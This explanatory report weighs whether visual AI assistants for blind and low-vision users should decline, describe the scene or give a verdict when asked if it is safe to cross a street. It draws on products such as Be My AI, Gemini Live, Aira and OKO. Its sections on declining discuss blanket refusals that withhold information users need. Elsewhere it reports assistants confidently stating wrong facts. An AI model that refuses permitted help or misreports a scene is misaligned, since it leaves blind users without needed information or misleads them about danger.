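# How visual AI assistants should answer blind and low-vision users' questions about physical safety

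## The assistants, their users and what "is it safe to cross?" asks

A visual AI assistant is an app or wearable device that uses camera images to answer a user's questions in speech or text. Blind and low-vision people use these assistants to read labels, find dropped objects, match clothes and get descriptions of unfamiliar rooms. They also ask about physical safety, such as whether a burner is off, whether there is a step ahead or whether it is safe to cross the street. People who build, study and use these products disagree about how an assistant should answer such questions. Some think it should decline. Others think it should give a scene report, such as "the walk signal is lit", and leave the decision to the user. Still others think it should give a safety verdict, such as "you can cross now", and state the risk that the verdict is wrong.

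Many people might ask an assistant whether it is safe to cross. *From White Canes to Edge AI* (Zandi, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 108 studies on navigation aids, cites World Health Organization figures of about 43 million blind people and 295 million with moderate to severe visual impairment. Many in the larger group have some view of the street. They might see a moving shape or the line of the kerb but not the signal on the far side. Two users who ask the same question may therefore be missing quite different facts.

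### The assistants in late 2026

Be My Eyes began in 2015 as an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers over live video. In March 2026 it passed one million blind or low-vision users and ten million volunteers (Be My Eyes, 2026), and Double Tap's *Be My Eyes Surpasses 1 Million Users* reports around 16,000 new users a month. The one million figure counts sign-ups and does not separate people who call volunteers from those who use Be My AI, the assistant that the company added in 2023, originally on OpenAI's GPT-4 model. The user takes a photo, and Be My AI describes it and can answer follow-up questions. Mirchandani (2026), in *AI can describe a picture*, reports a University of Maryland study in which Be My AI often gave lengthy answers instead of the specific information the user needed.

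Many blind people also use general chatbots. OpenAI's ChatGPT accepts photos and, in its voice mode, live video from the phone's camera. Google's Gemini app offers the same under the name Gemini Live, and on 1 October 2026 Google added Guided Vision, a mode designed for blind and low-vision users. *Gemini Live's camera just became much more useful for accessibility* (Keverenge, 2026) lists the mode's uses: tiny print, appliance controls, a lost earbud, the layout of a room. When the camera points the wrong way, Guided Vision gives spoken instructions to pan right, tilt down or step back. Google does not offer it as a navigation aid. The underlying models are changing quickly. On 2 December Google released Gemini 4 Live, which cuts voice response times to less than a third, according to *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live, cutting voice response times* (McNeal, 2026). Google's own announcement,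 *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* (Li and Crew, 2026), also advertises "proactive video" and use on glasses.

Aira, a company whose trained sighted interpreters describe a user's live video remotely, helped train and test Guided Vision. Its staff spent tens of thousands of hours interpreting data to train the system, and more than 1,000 of its customers tested it, according to Digital Matters' *Guided Vision in Gemini Live* (2026). Aira also built its own AI interpreter with Google DeepMind. In the first trials, a human interpreter sat in silently on every session and could take over if the AI made things up, and outdoor navigation was excluded, according to Danielsen's *Google and Aira Launch AI Visual Interpreter Pilot Project* (2025). The system could also watch for an object, so a user could sweep a phone across a farmers' market and hear when the bananas came into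 view. By May 2026, the AI interpreter was available on Meta's smart glasses, and Aira was keeping its few hundred human interpreters, as Semafor's *How AI is making assistance for the visually impaired more accessible* (2026) reports. Aira's chief executive said the AI still could not, for example, work out how many stairs remain in a staircase.

Meta's glasses have become the common hardware for much of this. They run Meta's own assistant, Be My Eyes, Aira and ScribeMe, an app by a blind Egyptian entrepreneur that has thousands of users in 140 countries. *Blind Egyptian entrepreneur's AI app helps others 'see' the world* (Rizk, Fahmy and Ezz, 2026) describes a blind 16-year-old who used ScribeMe through the glasses on safari and heard a running commentary on the animals, including how far away they were. Glasses appeal to pedestrians because a cane or a guide dog's harness already takes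 up one hand.

Microsoft's Seeing AI, a free phone app, has separate modes for short text, documents, products and scenes. Envision (2026) announced in April that it had moved scene description and visual question answering onto the phone, so they no longer need a connection to a data centre.

### How an answer comes about

Suppose a user at a kerb asks a phone assistant about the road. The microphone records the question, and either a speech recogniser turns it into text or the model takes in the audio directly. The app captures a camera frame, shrinks and compresses it, and usually sends it over the network to a data centre. A vision-language model, an AI model that takes images and text and produces text, divides the picture into small patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers. It processes these together with the question and generates the answer a fragment at a time. A speech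 synthesiser then reads the answer aloud. Some newer systems skip that last step. Firebase's *Limits and specs*, a page for developers, lists audio as the only output of the Live API, which other companies use to build on Google's live models.

Smart glasses work in much the same way. The original Ray-Ban Meta has a 12-megapixel camera, five microphones and two speakers. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that such devices do light processing on board and leave the heavy reasoning to the cloud, because current wearable chips cannot run the large models.

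Most of these products don't measure distance or speed, so the model has to infer both from how things look, as a person does from a photograph. Some glasses have depth sensors, but Yuan and colleagues list spatial awareness for only three of the twelve products they compare, and for neither of the two Meta models.

The model receives live video as a series of stills, though to the user it feels like a phone call with a sighted person. Google Cloud's *Send audio and video streams* tells developers to send one frame per second, at 768 by 768 pixels. A car at 30 mph travels 44 feet (13 metres) between frames.

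Still, a series of frames can support answers that a single photo cannot. A model can tell a moving car from a parked one by comparing frames. The user need not take a new picture for each question, and the assistant can help the user aim the camera. Google DeepMind's *Project Astra*, the research page for the prototype behind Aira's AI, describes a system that reacts as the camera view moves. In May 2025, a member of the AppleVis forum for blind users tried Gemini's live video in a living room (SeasonKing, 2025, *Wo! Google Gemini live is getting close*). The tester reported panning quickly around the room and asking about an earbuds case, which the assistant detected only when the phone was pointing straight at it from close by. That test is a year and a half old, and the models have improved a great deal since. But crossing a street calls for a quick look left and right, which yields very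 few pictures at one frame a second.

### Crossing a street without sight

Blind people crossed streets long before visual AI assistants existed, and most who do so have had orientation and mobility training, in which professionals teach people with little or no sight to travel safely. *Google Gemini features for users with a vision impairment*, a guide to the app from the British charity Guide Dogs, recommends live video but notes that it is not a direct replacement for those skills.

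A white cane detects the kerb, the slope of a ramp and ground-level obstacles within about a stride. It misses obstacles at head height and can't detect approaching cars. A guide dog leads its handler around obstacles and stops at crossings, but the handler decides when to go. Schools train dogs to refuse a command that would take the pair into the path of a vehicle, but this is a last resort, and handlers learn not to rely on the dog to judge traffic.

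That judgement rests mostly on hearing. Zandi and colleagues call hearing a second channel of spatial awareness that picks up things outside any camera's field of view. They say canes and guide dogs have lasted partly because both leave the ears free. Many electronic aids fill the ears with alerts. A visual assistant's spoken answer has the same drawback, because the user is listening to it when they most need to hear an engine.

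At a junction with traffic lights, the main cue is parallel traffic, the vehicles on the street that runs alongside the traveller's path. When those vehicles surge forward, their light has just turned green, and the drivers who would cross the traveller's path have a red light. The traveller learns to start with the surge, which gives the most time to cross. Some junctions also have accessible pedestrian signals, devices that sound and vibrate when the walk sign comes on. These indicate only the state of the signal, so the traveller still has to detect drivers who turn across the crossing or run the light.

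Where there is no signal, the traveller has two main methods. One is to wait until drivers in every approaching lane have stopped. But blind pedestrians sometimes believe a driver has stopped when none has, particularly in noise or when the car stops some way back, and a stopped car in one lane can mask a moving one in the next. The other method is to wait for quiet and cross when nothing is coming.

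Waiting for quiet works only if quiet means that the road is clear. Dona Sauerburger, an American orientation and mobility specialist, coined the term "situation of uncertainty" for a crossing where the traveller cannot detect traffic early enough to know that it is clear. The traveller may hear nothing and still not know whether it is safe to step out, because a car that would arrive mid-crossing may be too far away or too well screened to hear. A bend, the brow of a hill, a parked vehicle or the noise of a lawnmower can cause this. Conditions change, so a corner that is easy to judge at six in the morning may be impossible to judge at noon.

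Training also teaches travellers what to do when a crossing is uncertain. They can walk to a spot with better hearing or a better line of sight, go to a junction with a signal, ask a passer-by or shopkeeper for help, or take a bus or taxi to avoid crossing. In some places it is reasonable to start crossing when it is quiet and turn back if a vehicle becomes audible before the halfway point. This is only reasonable for someone who can hear vehicles far enough away to be sure of clearing at least half the street, and it may not be possible with a guide dog. An assistant that only replies "I can't help with that" leaves out all of these options, which a traveller without training may not know.

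### A street with a parked van

For example, a blind pedestrian wants to cross a two-lane street with no signal. Traffic drives on the right at 30 mph, or 44 feet per second. A van at the near kerb blocks the view to the pedestrian's left.

Suppose a street is 30 feet (9 metres) wide, with an 8-foot parking strip on the near side and then two 11-foot lanes. A pedestrian walking at 4 feet per second needs 7.5 seconds to reach the far kerb, and one walking at 3 feet per second needs 10. Cars from the right use the far lane, and a car travelling at a steady 30 mph covers 330 feet while the faster pedestrian crosses and 440 feet while the slower one does. To know that the far lane is clear, either the pedestrian or the assistant must be able to detect a car at least the length of a football pitch away. In a 768-pixel frame from a lens with a 70-degree field of view, a car 330 feet away is about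 eleven pixels wide.

Cars from the left use the near lane, beyond the van. The faster pedestrian enters that lane after 2 seconds and leaves it after 4.75, so the dangerous cars are those roughly 90 to 210 feet away when the pedestrian steps off the kerb. If the near end of the van is 10 feet to the pedestrian's left, the van is 7 feet wide, and the pedestrian stands a foot back from the kerb with a camera, the line of sight past the van's outer corner reaches no more than 25 feet along the near lane. The van therefore hides all the dangerous cars. Even a perfect model with a perfect camera could truthfully report that no car is in view, and the report would give almost no information about whether one is coming.

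These figures assume that no driver brakes, though many would, and that the pedestrian commits to the whole crossing from the kerb. A sighted person in the same spot would walk out to the van's outer corner and look again, and a camera would also have the whole lane in view from there. A blind pedestrian can listen again from that corner, though this means standing at the edge of moving traffic, or can walk along the pavement until the van is no longer in the way. Whether the original spot is a situation of uncertainty depends on whether this pedestrian can hear a car 210 feet away, with a van in between, over that day's background noise.

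### What the crossing question contains

A user who asks "Is it safe to cross?" is asking at least six questions, and a camera is well suited to answering only some of them.

| Part of the question | What one photo can show | What live video adds |
|---|---|---|
| State of the signal | Yes, if the right signal is in the frame | The moment at which it changes |
| Approaching vehicles | Those in the frame, but not their speed | Rough speed and direction, on the side where the camera points |
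| Hidden areas | That something blocks the view, but not what is behind it | Nothing, unless the user moves |
| Length of the crossing | Roughly, from lanes and markings | Little |
| What drivers will do | No; at most that a car looks stationary | Whether a car is slowing down |
| The user's walking speed | No | Only after the user has set off |

The pedestrian signal is the easiest part of the question to answer from a photo, but the photo can still leave out needed information. A junction has several pedestrian signals, and a phone held slightly askew may capture the one for the other street. A photo also doesn't show whether a walk sign has been lit for one second or ten, though a countdown display helps if the camera can resolve it.

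Part of the difficulty with vehicles is that traffic comes from both sides and a phone camera faces only one way at a time. By the time the user has swung the phone from left to right, the picture of the left is several seconds old, whereas the user can hear both sides at once. However, a camera can pick out a cyclist or a quiet electric car that the user cannot hear, and the assistant would then be providing information the user has no other way to get.

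The last two rows of the table concern the driver and the user. An assistant can't tell for certain from an image whether a driver who is slowing down has noticed the pedestrian or is looking for a house number. The user usually knows their own walking speed far better than the assistant does. Walking at 3 feet per second instead of 4 added 110 feet to the distance at which a car in the far lane matters, so an answer that ignores walking speed can be right for one user and wrong for another at the same kerb. Glasses contain motion sensors that could in principle measure the wearer's pace on the way to the crossing.

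Someone who had all six facts would still have to decide how much risk to accept before calling the crossing "safe", and people differ on that, whether or not they are sighted. Orientation and mobility teachers treat this threshold as the traveller's own, and hold that nobody should have to take on more risk than they are willing to accept. A safety verdict depends on some threshold, even if the user isn't told what it is, while a scene report doesn't, although the details included can still push the user toward a decision. At the kerb beside the van, for example, "No cars in view" would be true, but many people would hear it as permission to go.

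### Burners, steps and platform edges

Other safety questions look similar and behave differently, mainly because of how fast the facts change and what a mistake costs.

The answer to "Is the burner off?" changes only when somebody turns a knob, so a photo of the cooker stays accurate for minutes. A wrong "yes" can cause a burn or a fire, but the user can check by feeling the position of the knob or holding a hand well above the ring. The word "off" can mislead, because an electric plate that is off can still be hot enough to injure and look the same in a picture as a cold one.

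The answer to "Is there a step down?" does not change while the user stands there. A wrong answer can cause a fall, possibly a bad one. But a user who is still using a cane will find the edge on its next sweep, so an assistant that misses a step has usually only failed to give early warning. An assistant that is right nearly every time may tempt people to stop using the cane.

A question about the distance to a platform edge is more like the street-crossing question. The user is walking toward a fixed edge, so "two metres ahead" is out of date after a couple of steps, and a fall onto the track can kill. The assistant also has to give a distance, which it can only estimate from a single ordinary camera. The platform is more manageable than a crossing because the user can stop walking, which keeps the answer from changing, and can check for the edge by touch, using a cane and, at many stations,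 a strip of textured paving.

At a crossing, the cars keep moving even when the user stands still, so the facts that matter most can reverse within two or three seconds. An assistant that wrongly says or implies that the way is clear has given a false clear, which can be fatal when traffic is moving at 30 mph. The user can't test the answer with a cane before stepping out. They can only listen, and in front of the parked van they may not hear a car coming.

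## The view that the assistant should decline

Some organisations think an assistant should not answer at all when a user asks whether it is safe to cross a street, because a mistake could be fatal and the user can't check the answer. Be My Eyes has the most explicit rule. Its *Terms of Service* (2026) took effect on 12 February for new users and 1 March for existing users. The safety guidelines in the terms begin with an instruction not to use the service to cross the street, on the grounds that there are "too many variables for volunteers or artificial intelligence" to manage a crossing safely. The company also forbids people to use its services in place of a white cane, guide dog or other mobility aid, or to rely on Be My AI as the only basis for an action that could hurt someone.

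The sole-basis rule seems to allow a user to ask about a burner and then feel the knob, although a broader clause forbids any critical use that could affect health or safety. At a street crossing, a user who listens to the traffic, judges it clear and asks Be My AI only to confirm the walk sign still breaks the terms.

### Where the rule came from

The rule dates from the first version of Be My AI. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), the safety report on the model behind that version, describes a pilot that began in March 2023 with nearly 200 blind and low-vision testers. By September, 16,000 people were testing the assistant and requesting about 25,000 descriptions a day. Testers complained that it sometimes made basic errors in a matter-of-fact tone. One said it had "very confidently" reported an item on a menu that wasn't there. Errors became less frequent and less severe during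 the pilot, but Be My Eyes still warned people not to rely on the assistant for reading prescriptions, checking ingredients for allergens or crossing the street.

In 2023 the concern was that the AI made things up. The 2026 terms also cover sighted volunteers, who don't have that problem, so a better model would no longer be enough reason to drop the rule.

### Why decline

A camera at the kerb can't show everything a person needs to know to judge whether it is safe to cross, and a volunteer watching the same video is missing the same information.

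*So you're thinking of getting smart glasses?*, a guide from the British sight-loss charity Blind Veterans UK, gives a narrower reason. It advises readers never to rely on smart glasses to cross the road, identify a moving hazard or do anything else that requires being sure of speed, distance or motion. Kelley, who reviewed Meta's glasses for the American Foundation for the Blind in 2025, likewise judged their assistant too slow and too inaccurate for street crossings. Models have become faster and more accurate since then, so this reason has probably weakened, but the problem of the missing facts has not.

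People who favour declining don't have to claim that the assistant is usually wrong, because even a very accurate assistant will make dangerous mistakes if people use it often enough. Suppose a user asks at four crossings a day, or 1,460 times a year, and one answer in a thousand wrongly says the road is clear. That user would get one or two such answers a year, and ten thousand such users would get about 14,600. Most would do no harm, because the driver would brake or the user would hear the car, but some might. A refusal usually means a wait, a detour or a request for help. This comparison is somewhat incomplete, since people also misjudge traffic without an assistant, and what matters is how many extra mistakes it causes or prevents.

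Another worry is that reliance grows gradually. Someone might begin by asking the assistant about the walk sign while listening carefully to the traffic, then listen a little less after each correct answer. *More Than Just Access* (2026), a study of how blind and low-vision people use generative AI, raises the related risk that trust earned in low-stakes exchanges carries over to other uses. A flat rule against asking about crossings is easy to remember and doesn't depend on users noticing that their habits have changed. However, the study recommends that assistants communicate in ways that suit the task, which is a milder remedy than refusal.

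### Bans, warnings and refusals

Companies can use a ban, a warning or a refusal to discourage users from asking whether it is safe to cross a street, and people often confuse these. A ban is a term of use that forbids the user to do something. A warning is a notice, perhaps in a manual or on a screen, that doing it is risky. A refusal is when the model declines to answer. A company can have a strict ban even if its model still answers the question.

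Be My Eyes' rule is a ban, and breaking it immediately ends the user's right to use the service, at least on paper. The company's community guidelines also list use in dangerous situations as grounds for suspension, along with dating and pranks. Yet it evidently expects people to break the rule, because it urges anyone who ignores the restrictions on Be My AI to have a human review the results before acting. Whether or not a court would enforce these terms, a user who reports a near miss at a crossing is also admitting to a breach, and might lose the app they use to read their mail.

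Microsoft's *Seeing AI User Manual* (2024) warns people not to use the app where they could be harmed or injured, or as their primary or exclusive means of learning about their environment. It makes the user responsible for assessing the risk. Seeing AI is a class I medical device under European Union rules, the lowest-risk class, and Microsoft asks users to report any serious incident to it and to the national authority. Taken literally, the warning about harm rules out most kitchens and staircases as well as roads, which is hard to reconcile with the app's purpose of adding to a blind person's awareness of their surroundings. The warning is also too broad to give users much help in telling dangerous uses from ordinary ones.

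Meta's safety guide for its Ray-Ban Display glasses warns against critical or life-saving uses and advises precautions around traffic and stairs. It also says that walking directions may be wrong, so wearers should compare them with their surroundings and defer to posted signs. This advice is sensible only for wearers who can see the signs. According to the technology site UploadVR, Meta's terms also warn people not to rely on its AI.

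None of this determines what the model does when a user asks. Chang, Natalie and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance*, watched eight blind and low-vision people use ChatGPT's live video. The app displayed a warning against using it for live navigation or safety decisions, but the warning vanished quickly and screen readers could not read it out. The model then gave directions to doors, lifts and stairs anyway, and they were often wrong.

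Companies can train models to refuse certain requests. In 2023 OpenAI got GPT-4V to refuse more than 98% of requests to identify people in photos. No comparable figure seems to exist for street crossings, and nobody appears to have published a test that asks the models of late 2026 "Is it safe to cross?" It is therefore unclear whether they would decline, describe the scene or say "go ahead", and their responses may well vary with the product and the wording of the question.

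OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), on the voice models released for ChatGPT in July, reports tests of how the models handle subjects such as self-harm, illicit behaviour and emotional reliance, but no test of advice about physical surroundings. The system can interrupt its own answer and play a spoken safety message when it detects unsafe content. OpenAI could presumably use the same mechanism to warn blind users aloud.

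### People ask anyway

Some users already rely on these assistants when crossing streets. Digital Watch's *AI smart glasses give blind users new independence* mentions Emilee Schevers, who relies on Meta's glasses to confirm the traffic signal before she crosses. *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025), a study of Be My AI users, found that people use the app to work out where they are and which way they face, but often also need human help and mobility skills to travel safely. On the website of HumanWare, a maker of assistive devices, a blind traveller looks forward to hands-free reading of the walk sign, to use alongside "solid orientation and mobility skills" and listening to the traffic. Double Tap's *HumanWare's Prototype AI Features for Ray-Ban Meta Glasses* lists street-crossing detection among the features the company is prototyping.

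That traveller wants one more source of information and doesn't plan to hand over the decision. The argument about gradual reliance still applies, but the argument that a camera can't supply all the facts is weaker when the traveller wants only one of them.

A refusal also leaves the user knowing no more about the road than before. *Cripping AI* (2026), which examines AI through disabled people's experience, argues more generally that the guardrails companies build into models can keep blind people from getting information they need.

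A refusal is easy to get around. A user who hears "I can't tell you whether it's safe" can ask whether the walk sign is lit, and then whether there are any cars. If the assistant answers, the user has a description of the scene and the refusal has achieved very little. To prevent this, the assistant would have to decline to describe streets at all, and the user would also lose shop names, street signs and bus numbers. The user might also switch to another app that answers.

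Warnings of danger cause a similar problem. Suppose an assistant declines to help with crossings but makes an exception whenever it sees a vehicle. After a few such warnings, users will start to take its ordinary refusal to mean that nothing is coming, and the refusal will become an unintended safety verdict. To decline consistently, the assistant would have to say nothing about a lorry it could see coming, which few people would want to defend.

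### What the makers advertise

Companies that tell blind users not to rely on their assistants outdoors also encourage them to use the assistants there. Be My Eyes said in *Announcing 'Be My AI'* (2023) that the app should not replace a cane or a guide dog, and suggested using it to read the number of a bus at the station. The advice is consistent, since reading a bus number isn't crossing a road, but a user who follows it will have the assistant in hand near traffic.

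In May 2024, OpenAI and Be My Eyes went further in a film demonstrating GPT-4o, then OpenAI's new model, which could respond to live video. A blind man in London asked whether the king was at Buckingham Palace, and the assistant worked out the answer from the flag. It also described ducks on the water to him. He then asked it to tell him when a taxi with its light on was approaching. It spotted one, told him which side of the road the taxi was on and said to get ready to wave.

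The man was hailing a taxi, not crossing a road, and a mistake would only have made him miss a ride. But picking out a moving vehicle and speaking in time for the user to act is much of what a crossing requires. Someone who watched the film could reasonably conclude that the assistant was able to judge traffic, whatever the terms of use said.

Meta's marketing is harder to reconcile with the rules. Meta's *AI glasses empower people who are blind or low-vision* promises "Confidence in every step" and says that Be My Eyes volunteers can help wearers navigate their surroundings, but Be My Eyes forbids using those volunteers for crossings or as a mobility aid. Sight-loss organisations also disagree with each other. Blind Veterans UK tells readers never to rely on smart glasses to cross the road, while Vision Australia introduces Meta's glasses as "a powerful tool for navigating the world".

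This suggests that a ban buried in the terms won't stop people from relying on an assistant at crossings, because the advertisements reach users more easily than the terms do. Declining may still be the right policy, but if the aim is to stop that reliance, the assistant itself has to refuse and the advertising has to be consistent with the refusal.

### Handing over to a person

People who favour declining can reply that a refusal need not leave the user without help, because the assistant can pass the question to a human. Since the 2023 pilot, Be My Eyes has let users leave an AI session and call a volunteer. Pratt Institute's *Assistive Technology* (2026) describes Call a Companion, a feature of Envision's glasses that sends live video to someone the wearer trusts, who can guide them by voice. Meta's glasses can do much the same through WhatsApp and Messenger.

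Declining and handing over to a volunteer works well for a question about a burner, because the volunteer can look at the knob and nothing changes in the meantime. At a crossing, Be My Eyes can't hand over to its volunteers, because the ban covers them too. A friend on a video call isn't bound by that ban, but sees only what the camera shows, after a slight delay, and may never have learned how blind people cross streets. A passer-by can help much more, because they can look both ways, step around an obstacle and offer an arm.

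But there may be nobody nearby to ask, particularly on quiet roads without signals. Some people also dislike being told by a machine to ask someone else. When ChatGPT told a participant in a study by Chang and colleagues that she might have to check a sign or ask someone nearby, she said that a blind person might feel dismissed.

In *Can Meta Glasses Guide the Blind?*, Lachi, a legally blind recording artist who tried the glasses for Consumer Reports, sees asking for help differently. She often found airport staff and fellow travellers quicker than the AI, and she regards asking them as an extension of her independence. The difference may be partly that Lachi chose to ask people, whereas the participant had asked a product for help and the product sent her elsewhere. Still, another participant in the same study made the case for declining when he said he would rather have no information than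 misleading information.

### The answer beside the parked van

At the kerb beside the parked van, an assistant following this view would say that it can't judge whether it is safe to cross. It might offer to call someone or suggest finding a junction with a signal. Declining is the right answer here because the near lane is hidden and no model could tell whether the way is clear. A pedestrian who heeds the refusal will stay on the kerb or go elsewhere.

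But the assistant would give the same reply at a junction with the walk sign lit and in full view. Because the refusal doesn't vary, the pedestrian can't learn from it that a van is in the way, or that they could get clear of it by walking a short distance along the pavement.

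## The view that it should describe and leave the decision to the user

People who favour description think the assistant should report what the camera shows and what blocks its view, including the van, and let the pedestrian decide whether to cross. Professional visual interpreters already work roughly this way, and Aira has published its rule for crossings.

### How human interpreters handle a crossing

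When the American Foundation for the Blind reviewed Aira in 2017, the company's interpreters were allowed to tell a caller that the light was green but not that it was safe to cross, and they could not offer opinions. An Aira vice-president explained that they were there to serve "as a set of eyes, not as a brain".

Aira's later advice to customers keeps the rule. Before a crossing, an interpreter can say how many lanes there are, whether the route across runs at an angle, and what might be in the way at each kerb. Once the caller steps into the road, the interpreter stays quiet unless the caller asks for basic information, such as whether they are veering, what is in their path and how far away the opposite kerb is.

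Aira treats description as less demanding than guidance. New interpreters who haven't finished their navigation training can describe a caller's surroundings in detail, but they tell the caller that they can't give directions or help them avoid objects. By the same reasoning, a company unsure how good its AI is might let it describe a street before letting it direct anyone across. Aira excluded outdoor navigation from its first AI trials.

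Lee, Reddie and colleagues (2018), in *Conversations for Vision*, interviewed four Aira interpreters and eight users about how they worked together. At the time, interpreters were not allowed to speak while a caller was crossing a street, partly so that their voice wouldn't distract the caller from the sound of traffic or cover it. The interpreters also had only a map and the caller's camera feed to work from. Speech is also slow, and one interpreter, Chris, said that some callers walked faster than he could describe what was in front of them.

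The rule was also meant to protect callers' independence. One interpreter said some callers might like being told what to do at a crossing, but this would undermine the skills they had learned and put them in more danger. The rule leaves the decision to the caller, who has the training, knows their own walking pace and is the one crossing.

However, silence can leave a caller in danger. Chris had twice watched a confused guide dog pull its handler into the middle of a junction as cars screeched past, and could say nothing. The rule now seems less strict, since callers can ask for help in the road, but Aira's advice mentions no exception for a caller who is in danger and hasn't asked. Developers who train an AI assistant to stay silent at junctions must also decide whether it should speak when a car is coming. Lee and colleagues suggest giving interpreters a way to send a vibration, which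 is quicker than a sentence and doesn't cover the sound of traffic.

Twelve interviews can explain why Aira adopted the rule but can't show that it prevents accidents. Hearing also isn't a safe fallback everywhere. *Is it safe to cross?* (Hwang, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that blind pedestrians face a higher risk than sighted ones and typically wait longer to cross, particularly in complex places such as roundabouts. If the assistant leaves the decision to the user, the user's safety depends a lot on how good its description is.

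### Reading only the signal

The narrowest useful scene report covers only the state of the pedestrian signal, and there is good evidence that knowing this helps. *Outdoor Localization Using BLE RSSI and Accessible Pedestrian Signals* summarises a study by Barlow and colleagues, who observed blind pedestrians at complex junctions before and after accessible signals were installed. Afterwards, the pedestrians set off sooner, began more crossings on their own and within the walk interval, finished more crossings before the signal changed, and asked for help less often. But those devices get their information directly from the traffic lights, while a phone has to read the signal from an image.

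OKO, an iPhone app from the Belgian company Ayes, tries to do the same job at junctions without such devices. The user holds the phone upright at chest height and points it across the road. When the app finds the pedestrian signal, it beeps or vibrates about once a second for "don't walk", faster for "walk" and in a third rhythm for the countdown. One App Store reviewer liked being able to feel the signal while listening to the traffic. Another, who uses hearing aids, called the constant beeping "distracting and dangerous" and wanted vibration alone.

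In *Does OKO Have the Green Light in the Blindness Community?*, Jackson reviewed OKO as a blind traveller and an orientation and mobility instructor. The app reported changes in the signal well once he had lined the phone up with it, but he found that hard to do. Ayes also promotes OKO as a way to walk straight, because the feedback stops when the user veers and the camera loses the signal. Jackson had trouble keeping the feedback going even on crossings he judged more or less straight, probably because his hand moved. *Street Crossing Aid Using Light-weight CNNs for the Visually Impaired* (2019) presents an earlier app that tells users to move left or right until they are in line with the zebra crossing, then helps them face the right way, and only then announces the colour of the light.

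There doesn't seem to be a controlled test of OKO's accuracy. Computable, a trade publication, reported that Ayes had trained the app on more than 150,000 images and that people were using it for 42,000 crossings a month, but neither number is an error rate. Most of the other evidence is anecdotal. In the comments on AppleVis' *Introducing OKO* (2023), one user called it "100% accurate" after a few weeks. Even 100 correct readings in a row would be compatible with an error rate of almost 3%. At that rate, someone who crosses four times a day would get a wrong reading about every eight days. In July 2025 another user reported that red countdown timers, which are common in Australia, confused the app, and that it was likely to lose the signal as they approached the far side.

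Ayes has struggled to supply even this one fact everywhere, partly because pedestrian signals differ from place to place. It never offered OKO in Quebec because of the signals there. In June 2024, users commenting on AppleVis' *Oko* found they could no longer download it in Britain or central Europe. After introducing a $4.99 monthly subscription in January 2025, Ayes withdrew the app from all of Canada so that nobody in Quebec would pay for something they couldn't use. In Double Tap's *Oko Navigation App Temporarily Pulled from Canada, But Set to Return Soon!* the company said it hoped to restore the app to the other provinces within about a week. People who build a route around a signal reader can lose that route when the company changes its business model. RCM student (2025), in *current version of the Oko Navigation app*, wrote that the withdrawal had stripped deafblind Canadians of their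 independence.

### Describing the junction before the walk

Much of what an Aira interpreter describes before a crossing, such as the number of lanes and the angle, rarely changes. A user can learn these details at home, where they don't have to listen for traffic and have plenty of time to ask follow-up questions. Aira's interpreters already plan routes with customers in advance and save the details for whichever interpreter takes the next call.

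*StreetViewAI* (Froehlich, Fiannaca and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI version of this idea. The system, since renamed StreetReaderAI, lets blind people explore Google's Street View photographs by keyboard and voice. The user turns in steps of 45 degrees or moves along the street to the next photo, usually 5 to 15 metres away. During a conversation, the system sends each new view to a Gemini model with the user's heading and a list of nearby places. The model can also answer questions about earlier views. Eleven blind people tried the system in a laboratory, on tasks such as checking a bus stop and previewing the walk to an ice cream shop. Some asked whether a street had a marked crosswalk or whether the traffic light had an accessible signal.

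The model answered 86.3% of 816 questions correctly, 3.9% incorrectly and 3.2% partly correctly. It gave no answer to the other 6.6%, mostly because it lacked information such as bus timetables. In 20 of the 32 wrong answers, the model reported that something, such as a bench or a bike rack, was absent when it was there. In another, it mistook a yellow speed bump for a crosswalk. Missing a traffic lane would do more harm than missing a bike rack, because it would give the user a false picture of the crossing.

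These results come from Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model from early 2025. Current models would probably do better, but Street View photos can still be out of date. Only a few participants thought about this, even though they had learned how to check when a photo was taken. Participants also had little way of telling good answers from bad ones. One said that the system seemed accurate, "but I don't have vision so I don't really know". Only about 6% of participants' exchanges with the model concerned safety or accessibility, so the overall score is weak evidence of how well the model describes junctions.

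Planning at home helps only with the lasting parts of a scene. When the system described a parked car, one participant pointed out that the car wouldn't still be there. On the street with the van, an old photo could show the two lanes, the lack of a signal and the parking strip, and the assistant could add that parked vehicles might block the view to the left. The assistant couldn't know about today's van, but a user who already knew the layout would need a much shorter answer at the kerb.

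### When a description works as a verdict

Aira's rule separates descriptions of the scene ("the light is green") from judgments about safety ("it's safe to cross"). One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the statement would still be true for a different user. "The walk signal is lit" is true for everyone at that kerb, but "You can cross now" depends on how fast the user walks and how much risk they accept. "There are no cars close enough to worry about" is also a judgment, though it is worded as a description, because it depends on the same two things.

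However, users can mistake even a plain description for a judgment about safety. Apple's editors wrote in the App Store listing for Ayes' *Oko* that the app lets people know when it's safe to cross, although it only detects the signal. Users can misread an assistant's reply that "no cars are visible" in the same way, because people expect a reply to answer the question they asked.

Suppose that, on the street with the van, each lane independently has a 10% chance of containing a dangerous car. The chance of at least one dangerous car is 19%. The user points the camera to the right, and the assistant correctly finds the far lane empty. The chance of a dangerous car falls to 10%, all of it in the lane behind the van. A user who hears "no cars are visible" and concludes that the road is clear overlooks this remaining risk.

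People who favour description can reply that the assistant should also say what the camera can't see. "The far lane looks empty, but I can't see the near lane" is much harder to mistake for permission to cross than "The far lane looks empty" alone. This only works if the assistant recognises that something is blocking its view, which is harder than listing the objects in the picture.

Describing a scene also involves judgement, because nobody can mention everything. Lee and colleagues found that Aira's interpreters learn to give safety information first, then directions, then general description. The interpreter has to decide what counts as safety information, and so does whoever writes the instructions for an AI model. *StreetReaderAI* (Froehlich, 2025) shows sample output that lists a crosswalk and parked cars, then adds a safety summary beginning "Use caution when crossing". That is mild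 advice, even though the system only describes photographs. An assistant can also make a crossing sound safer than it is without saying anything false, by mentioning the lit walk sign but leaving out a car waiting to turn.

The distinction between describing and deciding is still useful. To choose what to mention, the assistant needs a view about what matters at a crossing, but not about how much risk this particular user should take.

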